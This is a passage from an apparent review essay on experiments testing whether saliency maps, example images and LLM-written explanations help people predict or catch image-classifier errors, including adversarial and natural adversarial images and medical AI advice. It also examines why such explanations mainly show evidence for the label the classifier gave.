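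*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how *HIVE* tests classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, which are small patches from training images. *HIVE* sorts the prototypes by category and hides how strongly each one responded, though many of these classifiers don't reach decisions that way. It also asks people to rate vague concepts on a fine scale, and their ratings vary a lot. The objections about prototypes don't affect the Grad-CAM results, and the multiple-choice task doesn't depend on graded ratings.

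Kim and colleagues also asked participants how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to the one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving. These answers are hypothetical, and participants may have felt they were supposed to value the explanations they had just worked with. Taken at face value, though, the answers mean that people would accept a less accurate classifier to get explanations, and would give up more accuracy for them in high-risk uses.

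## Prediction studies: do explanations teach people when the classifier will fail?

Participants in a prediction task don't see the classifier's label and have to guess it. Saliency maps make people more likely to predict an error, for both natural adversarial and ordinary images. But in the four experiments that allow a comparison, people with maps predicted fewer than half of the errors. None of these experiments used artificially perturbed images.

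### Belief projection

People tend to assume that a classifier will label an image as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, which tested it with 631 online participants. Participants were told that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 unaltered ImageNet pictures, they chose which of two labels the robot had given, without finding out whether they were right. One picture showed a barn with a weathervane, and the options were "barn" and "flagpole". The robot, a ResNet-50, had labelled it "flagpole". It had mislabelled 100 of the 150 pictures.

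Someone who recognised every picture and expected the robot to agree would predict its label correctly for the 50 pictures it got right and wrongly for the 100 it got wrong. The 76 participants who saw the category names but no explanation came fairly close to this pattern, predicting the robot's label for 85% of the pictures it got right and 33% of those it got wrong.

Seven raters had said beforehand which pairs of categories they could tell apart. When a pair was more familiar, participants predicted more of the robot's correct labels but missed more of its mistakes, as one would expect if they simply gave their own answer.

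Other research groups have reached similar conclusions, including about newer AI systems. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) suggests that users of image classifiers expect AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. In a laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants overestimated how similar GPT-4o's choices were to people's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

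Belief projection can also distort what people conclude from an error they notice. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence about its overall performance. A user who sees the classifier label a jeep as an ambulance might therefore decide that it is bad at everything, even though an attack can cause such an error in a classifier that is usually right.

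### Explanations chosen for a simulated learner

Yang, Vong and colleagues produced their explanations by Bayesian teaching, a method that selects explanations by their effect on a simulated learner. For the barn, it works like this:

1. The program draws many random sets of four training images, two of barns and two of flagpoles.
2. For each set, the simulated learner calculates how probable it is that the picture $x$ belongs with the flagpoles:

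$$P(\text{flagpole}) = \frac{f(x \mid \tau_{\text{flagpole}})}{f(x \mid \tau_{\text{flagpole}}) + f(x \mid \tau_{\text{barn}})}$$

3. The program picks a set that gives the robot's actual label a probability above 0.8.

Here $\tau$ stands for the two examples from a category, and $f(x \mid \tau)$ measures how well the picture fits them. The researchers called sets with a probability above 0.8 "helpful". Other participants saw "random" sets, whose probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

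The saliency maps apply the same principle to pixels. The program covers the picture with each of 1,000 random smooth masks in turn and records the probability the classifier assigns to the label. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the label probable. If the classifier labels the picture "flagpole" whenever the weathervane is visible, the weathervane appears bright on the map.

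The helpful examples and the map of the picture both depend on the label that participants are trying to guess, so they contain hints about the answer. This makes the test easier than predicting what a classifier will do with a picture it hasn't processed yet.

Even so, the explanations had a modest effect, mainly making people less inclined to expect a correct label. The 66 people who saw category names, helpful examples and maps predicted 44% of the robot's errors, compared with 33% for people without explanations, but they also predicted fewer of its correct labels (79% compared with 85%). If every choice of the wrong label counts as expecting an error, sensitivity ($d'$) barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.65, while response bias ($c$) fell from 0.75 to 0.48 (calculated here from the published rates).

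The experiment had 15 conditions so that the researchers could separate the effects of maps and examples. Maps raised participants' odds of a correct prediction by about half when the classifier was wrong, and lowered them by about 43% when it was right (converted here from the published coefficients). Compared with random examples, helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction when the classifier was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. Simply showing examples made no significant difference in either case.

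### Natural adversarial images

Folke and colleagues, from the same research group, extended the test to natural adversarial images. They chose 30 categories and took three pictures from each: an ImageNet photograph that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, another that it had mislabelled, and a natural adversarial image from ImageNet-A that it had also mislabelled. For accordions, the classifier labelled the mislabelled ImageNet photograph "vacuum" and the ImageNet-A image "breastplate". Bayesian teaching yielded no suitable examples for one of the mislabelled ImageNet photographs, which left 89 pictures.

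Each of the four groups had 40 people. Folke and colleagues analysed the predictions with a logistic regression, which adds up coefficients into a score $s$ and converts the score into a probability. For a typical participant and category, the score on a natural adversarial image is

$$s = -1.06 + 1.01\,M + 0.46\,E - 0.53\,ME, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $M$ is 1 if the participant saw saliency maps and $E$ is 1 if the participant saw examples. With maps alone, $s$ is −0.05 and $p$ is 49%. The other two kinds of picture have additional coefficients. The paper reports only the coefficients and a chart, so the probabilities below are calculated here.

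| Classifier's label predicted | Natural adversarial errors | Ordinary errors | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people expected the classifier to label about three-quarters of the natural adversarial images correctly. Maps nearly doubled the share of errors they predicted, to 49%, but guessing would do about as well in a two-choice task. The maps therefore corrected much of people's false assumption that the classifier would be right, but did not enable them to predict its errors reliably. Shown the accordion, a typical participant with a map was about as likely to answer "accordion" as "breastplate".

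Participants still predicted 95% of the correct labels, so they weren't guessing throughout. Comparing the natural adversarial errors with the correct labels gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.27 without explanations, 1.58 with maps, 0.82 with examples and 1.09 with both (calculated here). Maps may therefore have improved people's judgment a little, while examples seem to have made it worse. Some of this sensitivity comes from the options themselves, because something in the picture had evidently suggested the wrong label to the classifier only when it misclassified the picture.

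Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures were natural adversarial images and the classifier mislabelled only those 10. At these rates, people without explanations would correctly predict about 3 of the 10 errors and wrongly predict about 27 others. With maps, they would correctly predict about 5 and wrongly predict about 53. In both cases, most of the errors they predicted would not have happened.

Folke and colleagues write that the improvement on adversarial images was about four times larger for maps than for examples. But by their coefficients (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples), it was only about twice as large, and in percentage points it was about 2.4 times as large.

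Examples had a weak effect even though Bayesian teaching had chosen only sets that led the simulated learner to the classifier's label. People who saw the same sets chose that label for 35% of the natural adversarial images. A likely reason is that the learner was a variant of the classifier and started from the classifier's weights for the two categories, so it needed little evidence to label an accordion a breastplate. Two pictures of breastplates may not be enough to convince a person. The 2021 experiment with 631 people is consistent with this explanation, since the learner's probability predicted how people would do when the classifier was right but not when it was wrong.

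Maps helped slightly more with natural adversarial errors than with ordinary ones. Folke and colleagues think this is because the classifier attends to strange features in adversarial cases, and the maps show those features. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but the comparison used 30 pictures of one kind and 29 of the other, so a few unusually revealing maps could have produced the difference.

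### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto used the same 89 pictures a year later. They report that their pilot work showed no clear distinction between errors on adversarial and ordinary images, so they treated all 59 errors as one type. The pilot result isn't conclusive, because they give no figures for it, but it is a reason to give little weight to the small difference in the earlier paper.

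Their main aim was to explain how people read a saliency map. They propose that people start by projecting their own belief onto the classifier. People then compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each label, and shift towards the label whose imagined map looks more like the real one. Leaving out constants that cancel, the theory says

$$P(c \mid m, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\,\exp\big(\lambda \cdot \operatorname{sim}(m, m_c)\big)$$

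Here $P(c \mid x)$ is how strongly people expect label $c$ before they see the map $m$, and $m_c$ is the map they would draw for that label. The similarity lies between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ determines how much it counts.

The altered jeep can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Before seeing the map, a user thinks there is a 26% chance that the classifier labeled the image "ambulance". The map highlights the red cross. Its similarity is 0.8 to the region the user would circle for "ambulance" and 0.4 to the region for "jeep". If $\lambda$ is 3, the odds of "ambulance" rise by a factor of $e^{3 \times (0.8 - 0.4)} \approx 3.3$, which raises the user's estimate from 26% to 54%.

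The formula also implies that some maps will not change the user's belief. A map that covers a whole dog, for example, fits "collie" and "Shetland sheepdog" equally well. A map that resembles neither of the maps the user imagined has no effect either. On this theory, a strange map raises suspicion only if it looks more like the map the user imagines for the wrong label than the one for the true label. This is hard to reconcile with Folke and colleagues' suggestion that maps work by showing strange features.

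To test the theory, Yang, Folke and Shafto had one set of participants draw the important regions, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives. Another 41 people predicted the classifier's labels without maps, which gave the starting beliefs, and 46 predicted them with maps. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with the answers people gave with maps (0.86). This correlation overstates how much the comparison of maps contributes, because the model already contained the starting beliefs about the same pictures. The comparison did significantly improve on predictions from those beliefs alone ($p$ = 0.006), which is a fairer test. The theory also did better than versions that compared maps pixel by pixel or dropped the rule that more similar maps count for more.

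The researchers loosened their planned exclusion rule for the drawings because it would have removed 82% of the people who drew regions for the true labels. They report much the same results under the stricter rule.

In this experiment, people with maps predicted 47% of the errors, and people without maps predicted 33%. For correct labels, the rates were 83% with maps and 86% without (calculated here from the published coefficients). These rates are less extreme than those for a typical participant in Folke and colleagues' experiment, probably because they are plain averages. The effect of the maps also varied a lot between pictures, and on 33 of the 89 the map made people's predictions worse.

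### Maps of other pictures

Participants in these experiments saw a map of the picture they were asked about. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a harder task, in which participants could learn only from other pictures, with or without maps. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, had to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar training images. The network had classified six of these correctly, had missed the animal in three, and had wrongly reported it in the other three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these training images.

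People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without ($p$ = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Because the network had failed on 8 of the 14, a participant who predicted failure every time would have scored 57%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. Those who saw maps mentioned features such as legs and outlines more often, so they had evidently looked at the maps, but this didn't help them much with new photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map can't show the influence of contrast or lighting, and doesn't show how much the score would drop if a feature were missing.

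The published averages make it possible to work out the results for people without maps, assuming groups of equal size. The pattern resembles that of the other experiments:

| Experiment | Errors predicted, without / with | Correct cases predicted, without / with | $d'$, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Vong and colleagues (maps and examples) | 33% / 44% | 85% / 79% | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Folke and colleagues (natural adversarial errors) | 26% / 49% | 97% / 95% | 1.27 / 1.58 |
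| Yang, Folke and Shafto | 33% / 47% | 86% / 83% | 0.64 / 0.88 |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 37% / 47% | 79% / 80% | 0.5 / 0.7 |

(Apart from the first row's percentages, these figures are calculated here.)

All the $d'$ values rise slightly with maps. The four experiments are not fully independent, because the first three come from one group and two of them use the same pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against reading much into their results for errors because they did not fully vary the order of the photographs.

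The low rates could mean that the maps were poor or that people can't make good use of maps. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities separately with heatmaps of known accuracy. Their 200 participants saw jagged curves, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A correct heatmap marked that stretch. After practising on 20 curves with feedback, participants correctly predicted 69% of the AI's decisions when the heatmaps were fully correct, but only 54% when the heatmaps overlapped the right stretch by 70%. So accuracy matters, but some participants scored close to chance even with fully correct heatmaps. Participants couldn't fall back on what they could see for themselves in the curves, so belief projection can't explain the failure. The task has little in common with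 judging photographs, however, and some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule.

With images, the usefulness of maps also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that how much a given method helped varied widely between scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, the same experiments showed no clear link between a map's correctness on the usual technical measures and how well people predicted.

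Researchers now use the prediction task for language models too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests language models' explanations of their own behavior, with both people and language models as the predictors. Replacing people with models is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that simulated participants can make their predictions without using the explanations. Replacing people would be particularly risky in research on belief projection, because belief projection is something people do.

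### Guessing the error when people know there is one

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told participants that the classifier was wrong, which removed belief projection from the task. Online workers saw an ordinary misclassified ImageNet picture with its true label and had to pick the classifier's label from a list that also included four random ImageNet categories. Some workers also saw five saliency maps: three from Extremal Perturbation, one from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture.

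The maps made people worse at this. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them, but the two conditions used different pictures, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed both problems by showing the same 200 new pictures to separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them, a significant difference.

Shen and Huang also sorted the pictures by the apparent cause of the error. These are the results of the second experiment:

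| Apparent cause of the error | Pictures | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier looked at only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Classifier named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The two categories look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Classifier relied on the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Official label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

The losses for similar categories and for backgrounds were significant, and they also appeared in the first experiment. The small gains in the first two rows were not significant. When two things look alike, people can usually identify the classifier's wrong label by choosing the option that most resembles the whole object, and a map that isolates a fifth of the picture may distract them from this. The loss on backgrounds is more troubling, because saliency maps are supposed to reveal when a classifier relies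 on the scene. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be inaccurate, or may work poorly when the classifier has failed. Showing five maps at once could also have confused people.

Shen and Huang's experiment measured something different from Folke and colleagues', so the results don't necessarily conflict. In Folke and colleagues' task, the wrong label was one of only two options, so the main difficulty was suspecting an error at all. Shen and Huang's participants knew the classifier had made an error and had to work out which wrong label it had given. Maps helped people suspect an error, but didn't help them identify the wrong label. People were already fairly good at identifying it without maps, as Zhou and Firestone's participants had been when they knew that the machine's answers were surprising.

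### Predicting an error and rejecting it

People who see each picture with its label seem able to oversee a classifier without being able to predict its errors, contrary to Folke and colleagues' view. Someone who recognises every picture and assumes that the classifier does too will miss every error in a prediction task. But if they then see the label "ambulance" on a picture of a jeep, they can tell that it's wrong and reject it. A score of 26% therefore doesn't mean that people would have accepted the other 74% of the wrong labels. In Nguyen and colleagues' accept-or-reject experiment, people without explanations rejected about 71% of the adversarial labels on everyday objects.

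Familiarity has opposite effects on predicting the classifier's errors and noticing them. A dog breeder who easily tells collies from Shetland sheepdogs will probably expect the classifier to do so too, and so predict fewer of its errors than a layperson would. But the breeder is also more likely to notice a wrong breed once the label appears.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee more rejections, since a participant who correctly predicts a wrong label may also have come to believe it. Yang, Vong and colleagues use the true label as a stand-in for what participants believed, which they consider defensible because people are good at recognising ImageNet pictures. That is reasonable for barns and flagpoles but less safe for two breeds of terrier, where an explanation could well change a layperson's mind about the breed. Asking participants what the picture shows, as well as what the classifier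 said, would have measured their beliefs directly.

Prediction matters more when nobody can check every label and someone has to decide in advance which kinds of picture a person should check. But the user then has no saliency maps for those pictures and must generalise from examples. Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study had to do the same, and seeing maps with the examples helped them predict less than one more photograph in 14 correctly.

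## Experiments on ordinary AI errors, mostly in medicine

In the experiments in this section, the AI made errors for ordinary reasons, such as a difficult image or limited training data, not because of an attack. The results still matter for adversarial images, because a user who sees a wrong label with an explanation usually can't tell what caused the error. These experiments are also newer than the ones on adversarial images, and many of the participants were doctors, who might use such a system.

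With adversarial errors, people probably react to a plausible explanation they can't verify as they do with ordinary errors, but they may catch the errors at different rates. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with everyday objects, people without explanations rejected more of the adversarial labels than of the ordinary wrong ones. Doctors might therefore catch more adversarial errors than these studies suggest, as long as the image still shows the signs of disease, which some of the tampered mammograms did not.

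### Lay people and physicians

In August 2026, researchers at Columbia, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere published a study in *Nature Medicine* of AI help with diagnosing skin diseases. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a notice from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports nearly 800 participants. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous. Primary care physicians had the harder task of differential diagnosis, working out which of many skin diseases an image might show.

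The researchers compared four displays, which Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes for MIT News:

- the AI's prediction with its confidence level
- the prediction with similar images
- the prediction with a heatmap
- the prediction with an explanation in plain language, written by a large language model (LLM)

All four displays made lay people more accurate overall, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. But the improvement came largely from people following the AI. With LLM explanations, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong, both the largest changes for any display.

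If these figures are percentage points relative to people's accuracy without AI, the LLM display helps lay people overall only if the AI is right on more than about 62% of the images. If it is right on 90% of ordinary images, they would gain 9.6 points on average. Assuming that people react to adversarial errors as they do to ordinary ones, an attacker would have to alter about 31% of the images to cancel that gain, but on each altered image people would be about 21 points less accurate than without the AI. The 62%, 9.6-point and 31% figures are calculated here.

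Some of the 21-point loss comes from the wrong prediction, since people may also follow a wrong answer that has no explanation. But the LLM explanations led to both the largest gain and the largest loss, which suggests that they made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. Nearest neighbours had a similar effect on people judging dog breeds and birds.

Lay people were also more convinced by LLM explanations that were vague or generic, and were more confident in their wrong answers when an LLM had helped them. A vague explanation may convince people because it gives them little to compare with the image. The participants who did worst without the AI, and so had the most to gain from its help, deferred to it most and were the easiest to mislead.

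The physicians' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI was wrong. They did best with the AI's prediction alone, and LLM explanations improved their accuracy the least. Xu, the lead author, thinks physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

The difference between lay people and physicians could also be due to their different tasks. To rule this out, the researchers gave the physicians' task to medical students, who deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. This supports Xu's account, although students and practising physicians differ in more than experience and may, for instance, have different habits with chatbots.

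The physicians deferred to the AI more if they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis, especially when it came with an LLM explanation. In the accept-or-reject experiments with adversarial images, people also judged each picture with the AI's label already in view. They might reject a label such as "ambulance" more often if they had first written down "jeep" and so had an answer of their own to defend. None of the experiments with adversarial images tested this.

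### Text compared with heatmaps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared text and heatmap explanations of chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read them but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers wanted people who knew enough not to depend wholly on the AI but could still use its help.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, the finding with a Grad-CAM heatmap, the finding with a text explanation, and the finding with both. Each finding was a single term, such as "pneumonia", and was correct in 70% of cases. Participants also saw some patient information, and said whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

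Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of the four displays and told participants that each came from a different AI model, so that a bad experience with one would not affect the next. The same classifier actually produced the findings for all four. The top 20% of participants received double pay, which gave them a reason to stay careful through all 80 cases.

Text explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. The combination was the most useful overall. The heatmap may have helped because it shows which part of the image the AI relied on, so a doctor can check the text against that area. A heatmap that doesn't match the text could also make a doctor suspicious. The text may have been especially persuasive because the model was trained on real radiology reports and so expressed certainty much as radiologists do.

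Three radiologists also rated how factually correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation can be correct even if the AI's finding is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung that has a different cause. How an explanation affected people depended on both:

| | Explanation with a low rating | Explanation with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Helps people notice the error | Misleads people into agreeing |
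| AI right | Makes people doubt a correct finding | Convinces people of a correct finding |

In one case, the AI wrongly reported atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, and the explanations were poor. Participants who saw these explanations judged the X-ray more accurately than those who saw only the finding. In another case, the AI wrongly reported bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated the explanations highly, and these explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI.

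A more accurate explanation is therefore not necessarily a better safeguard against adversarial images. The patch with the red cross is a factually correct explanation of "ambulance", because the picture does contain a red cross, but under Kayser and colleagues' scheme it counts as misleading.

Kayser and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the dermatology study, in which physicians resisted wrong advice even when a text explanation came with it. Expertise could be part of the reason, since Kayser and colleagues included students and chose non-specialists, but the physicians in the dermatology study weren't dermatologists either. Whether participants can make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may matter more. Kayser and colleagues' participants couldn't, because they saw the AI's finding together with the X-ray. Text explanations also made physicians in the dermatology study defer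 when they had no chance to make a diagnosis first.

Text explanations can also help doctors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of an LLM's explanation affects physicians' diagnoses. Physicians did 7.2% better when the LLM set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer ($p$ = 0.040), and 9.7% better than when it gave a differential diagnosis ($p$ = 0.004). Spitzer and Hendriks conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors. A physician who knows the subject may notice a faulty step in a written argument, whereas a heatmap has no steps to check. But physicians can also improve overall by accepting more of the correct answers, so the 7.2% alone doesn't show that they caught more of the wrong ones.

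The poor result for differential diagnoses is a little surprising, because showing neighbours from several likely categories seemed promising with bird images. Alternatives may help only if users can compare them with the image. Users can easily do this when shown a photograph of another bird, but when given only the name of another disease, they need to know what it looks like.

### Specialists with visual explanations

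Two experiments from 2025 gave visual explanations to specialists, who should be the people best able to check them. Neither experiment found a significant improvement over showing the AI's answer alone.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested 31 medical geneticists, who often recognise rare conditions partly from a patient's face. For photographs of 18 children and teenagers, the geneticists chose between five genetic syndromes and "unaffected". They then saw each photograph again with the predictions of a ResNet-50 and could change their answer. Thirteen geneticists also saw a saliency map and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to each prediction. The other 18 geneticists saw only the predictions.

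The researchers deliberately chose photographs so that the AI was wrong on six of the 18. This table shows how participants' answers changed once they had seen its predictions:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

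(Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale.)

When the AI was wrong, the average geneticist ended up with about 1.3 fewer correct answers out of six, with or without explanations. But the groups were too small to rule out a real difference between them. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 18 percentage points in favour of the prediction alone to 19 in favour of the explanations, or roughly one photograph in six either way (calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations).

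The geneticists also lost this much accuracy even though they were specialists and had answered every question on their own first. Experience and an independent first judgment seemed to protect the physicians in the dermatology study, but they were evidently not enough here. The AI's confidence may have contributed to the loss. For example, it misdiagnosed one person with Kabuki syndrome and gave the wrong syndrome a probability of 89.5%. Adversarial labels often come with high confidence scores too.

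The changes in confidence are more encouraging. Participants with explanations became more confident when the AI was right and less confident when it was wrong, and both changes were larger than in the group without explanations. If the effect is real, explanations made the geneticists doubt some wrong diagnoses without leading them to change their answers. In a clinic, a doctor with doubts could order a genetic test, but the experiment required an answer. But the variation between participants was large, and Sümer and colleagues say a larger study is needed to confirm the effect.

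The geneticists who saw the explanations generally did not find them useful. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the usefulness of the predictions at 0.54 on average, the saliency maps at −0.44 and the scores for parts of the face at −0.55. More than a third of the ratings for the maps were the lowest possible.

The other experiment used explanations that work more like nearest neighbours. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The AI was a prototype model, which compares regions of the image with regions of its training images. It might estimate 30 weeks because one region looks like the same region in a training image of a 30-week fetus. Participants saw these pairs of regions, marked with boxes and heatmaps.

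Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with the AI's estimate, then with the estimate and the explanation, with at least a day between rounds.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the AI's estimated range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

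The estimate clearly helped, but adding the explanation did not significantly reduce the error further. Nicolson and colleagues tested this as if each stage had involved different people. Comparing each person with themselves is more sensitive, but the effect, calculated here from the published individual changes, is still not significant ($p$ ≈ 0.35), with a 95% interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. Only confidence rose significantly when the explanation was added. The order of the stages was fixed, so practice may have contributed to any of these changes.

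An age estimate is rarely exactly right or wrong, so the researchers needed a new way to define appropriate reliance. Let $y$ be the true age, $\hat{y}_1$ the participant's estimate without AI, $\hat{y}_2$ the estimate with AI, and $\hat{y}_m$ the AI's estimate. The definition asks two questions:

$$R = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |\hat{y}_2 - \hat{y}_m| < |\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_m|, \qquad E = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |\hat{y}_m - y| < |\hat{y}_1 - y|$$

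$R$ is 1 if the participant moved towards the AI's estimate and 0 otherwise. $E$ is 1 if the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's initial estimate and 0 otherwise. Reliance is appropriate if $R = E$. Moving towards a worse estimate ($R = 1$, $E = 0$) is overreliance, and failing to move towards a better one ($R = 0$, $E = 1$) is under-reliance.

The measure is based on whether it made sense to follow the AI, not on whether the answer improved. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks, the participant first says 28 and the AI says 33. If the participant then settles on 30, the final answer is correct but counts as overreliance, because the AI's estimate was further off than the participant's first one.

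The measure also rewards people for always following a good AI. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, far less than the participants', so someone who moved towards its estimate every time would probably have scored well. If an attack made every estimate worse than the participant's own, someone with the same habit would score zero. A high score with a reliable AI is therefore weak evidence of how people would cope with an attack.

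Participants reacted very differently to the explanations. Six became more accurate with them, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most agreed with the AI on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, and wrote that the explanations had increased their trust. This participant benefited because the AI was better at the task, but an attacker would benefit from the same trust. Two other participants agreed with the AI on every image, with or without explanations. One of them said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

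People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve ($r$ = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error), but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so an organisation couldn't easily choose suitable users in advance. The participants also weren't specialists in exactly this task, because sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring its head and comparing the result with a growth chart, not by judging how the image looks. One participant complained that the algorithm used an area too unclear to analyse with the naked eye.

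### Whether users can check the explanation

The experiments with adversarial images suggested that explanations might help people who can check them and harm people who can't. The medical studies provide better evidence of the harm than of the benefit. Lay people with LLM explanations lost the most accuracy when the AI was wrong, just as people who saw nearest neighbours accepted more wrong labels for unfamiliar dog breeds. But the physicians, who were better able to check, did best with no explanation, and the geneticists made about as many mistakes with explanations as without. The main evidence that explanations can help people with medical training comes from Spitzer and colleagues' physicians and Kayser and colleagues' combined display.

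Müller's systematic review of saliency-map experiments, most of them outside medicine, found similarly mixed results. Maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference and sometimes made it worse. When people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its label, maps mostly helped if the AI was wrong. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image, and were mostly limited to cases in which the AI was right. A person checking a label has to judge the image and needs help most when the AI is wrong, but maps seldom helped in that situation.

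A user's profession also doesn't guarantee the specific knowledge needed to check an explanation. For the photograph of the person with Kabuki syndrome, the AI wrongly diagnosed 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, and the saliency map highlighted the eyebrows. People with Kabuki syndrome can have distinctive eyebrows, so the map for the wrong diagnosis highlighted a sign of the correct one. But a clinical expert on the research team thought many clinicians might not know this sign. The geneticists who saw the map were less confident in the wrong diagnosis than those who saw only the prediction, but their accuracy fell more.

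## Why an explanation is a weak witness against its own classifier

A saliency map normally shows what supports the label the classifier has given, so the geneticists who saw the highlighted eyebrows were looking at what supported the wrong diagnosis. Most of the explanations in these experiments work this way, which helps explain why they did so little to expose adversarial labels.

### Evidence for the label the classifier gave

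In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) define the score that a saliency map explains as

$$f(x) = z_{\hat{y}(x)}(x)$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the network's raw score for category $k$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label it gives the picture $x$. The true label doesn't appear in the formula. For the altered jeep, $f$ is the score for "ambulance". The simplest map, called Vanilla Gradient, marks the pixels on which this score depends most.

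Another common method, Integrated Gradients, divides the score among the pixels. For a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(\langle w, x \rangle)$, Bhusal and colleagues derive

$$\phi(x) = [f(x) - f(u)]\,\frac{(x-u) \odot w}{\langle w, x-u \rangle}$$

Here $w$ contains the weights, $H$ is the layer's activation function, $u$ is a reference picture (black in the paper), and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The fraction gives each pixel a share of a total of 1, and the bracket multiplies each share by how far the score exceeds the black picture's score. The higher an attack pushes the score for "ambulance", the more evidence for "ambulance" the formula distributes among the pixels.

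Such a map may also fail to show the attack. In a purely linear classifier, where $H$ changes nothing, each pixel value $x_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score. If an attack shifts every value by 0.007, the contribution of a mid-grey value of 0.5 changes by only 1.4% (calculated here). The "ambulance" map would look almost the same before and after the attack, with the red cross just as bright. But these small changes may add up over the whole picture and change the label, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. Deep networks aren't linear, so their maps can change more than this.

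Nearest neighbours have the same limitation, since there are always three closest ambulance images, however little they resemble the jeep. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment saw only the pictures and could not tell whether they were close matches by the classifier's measure.

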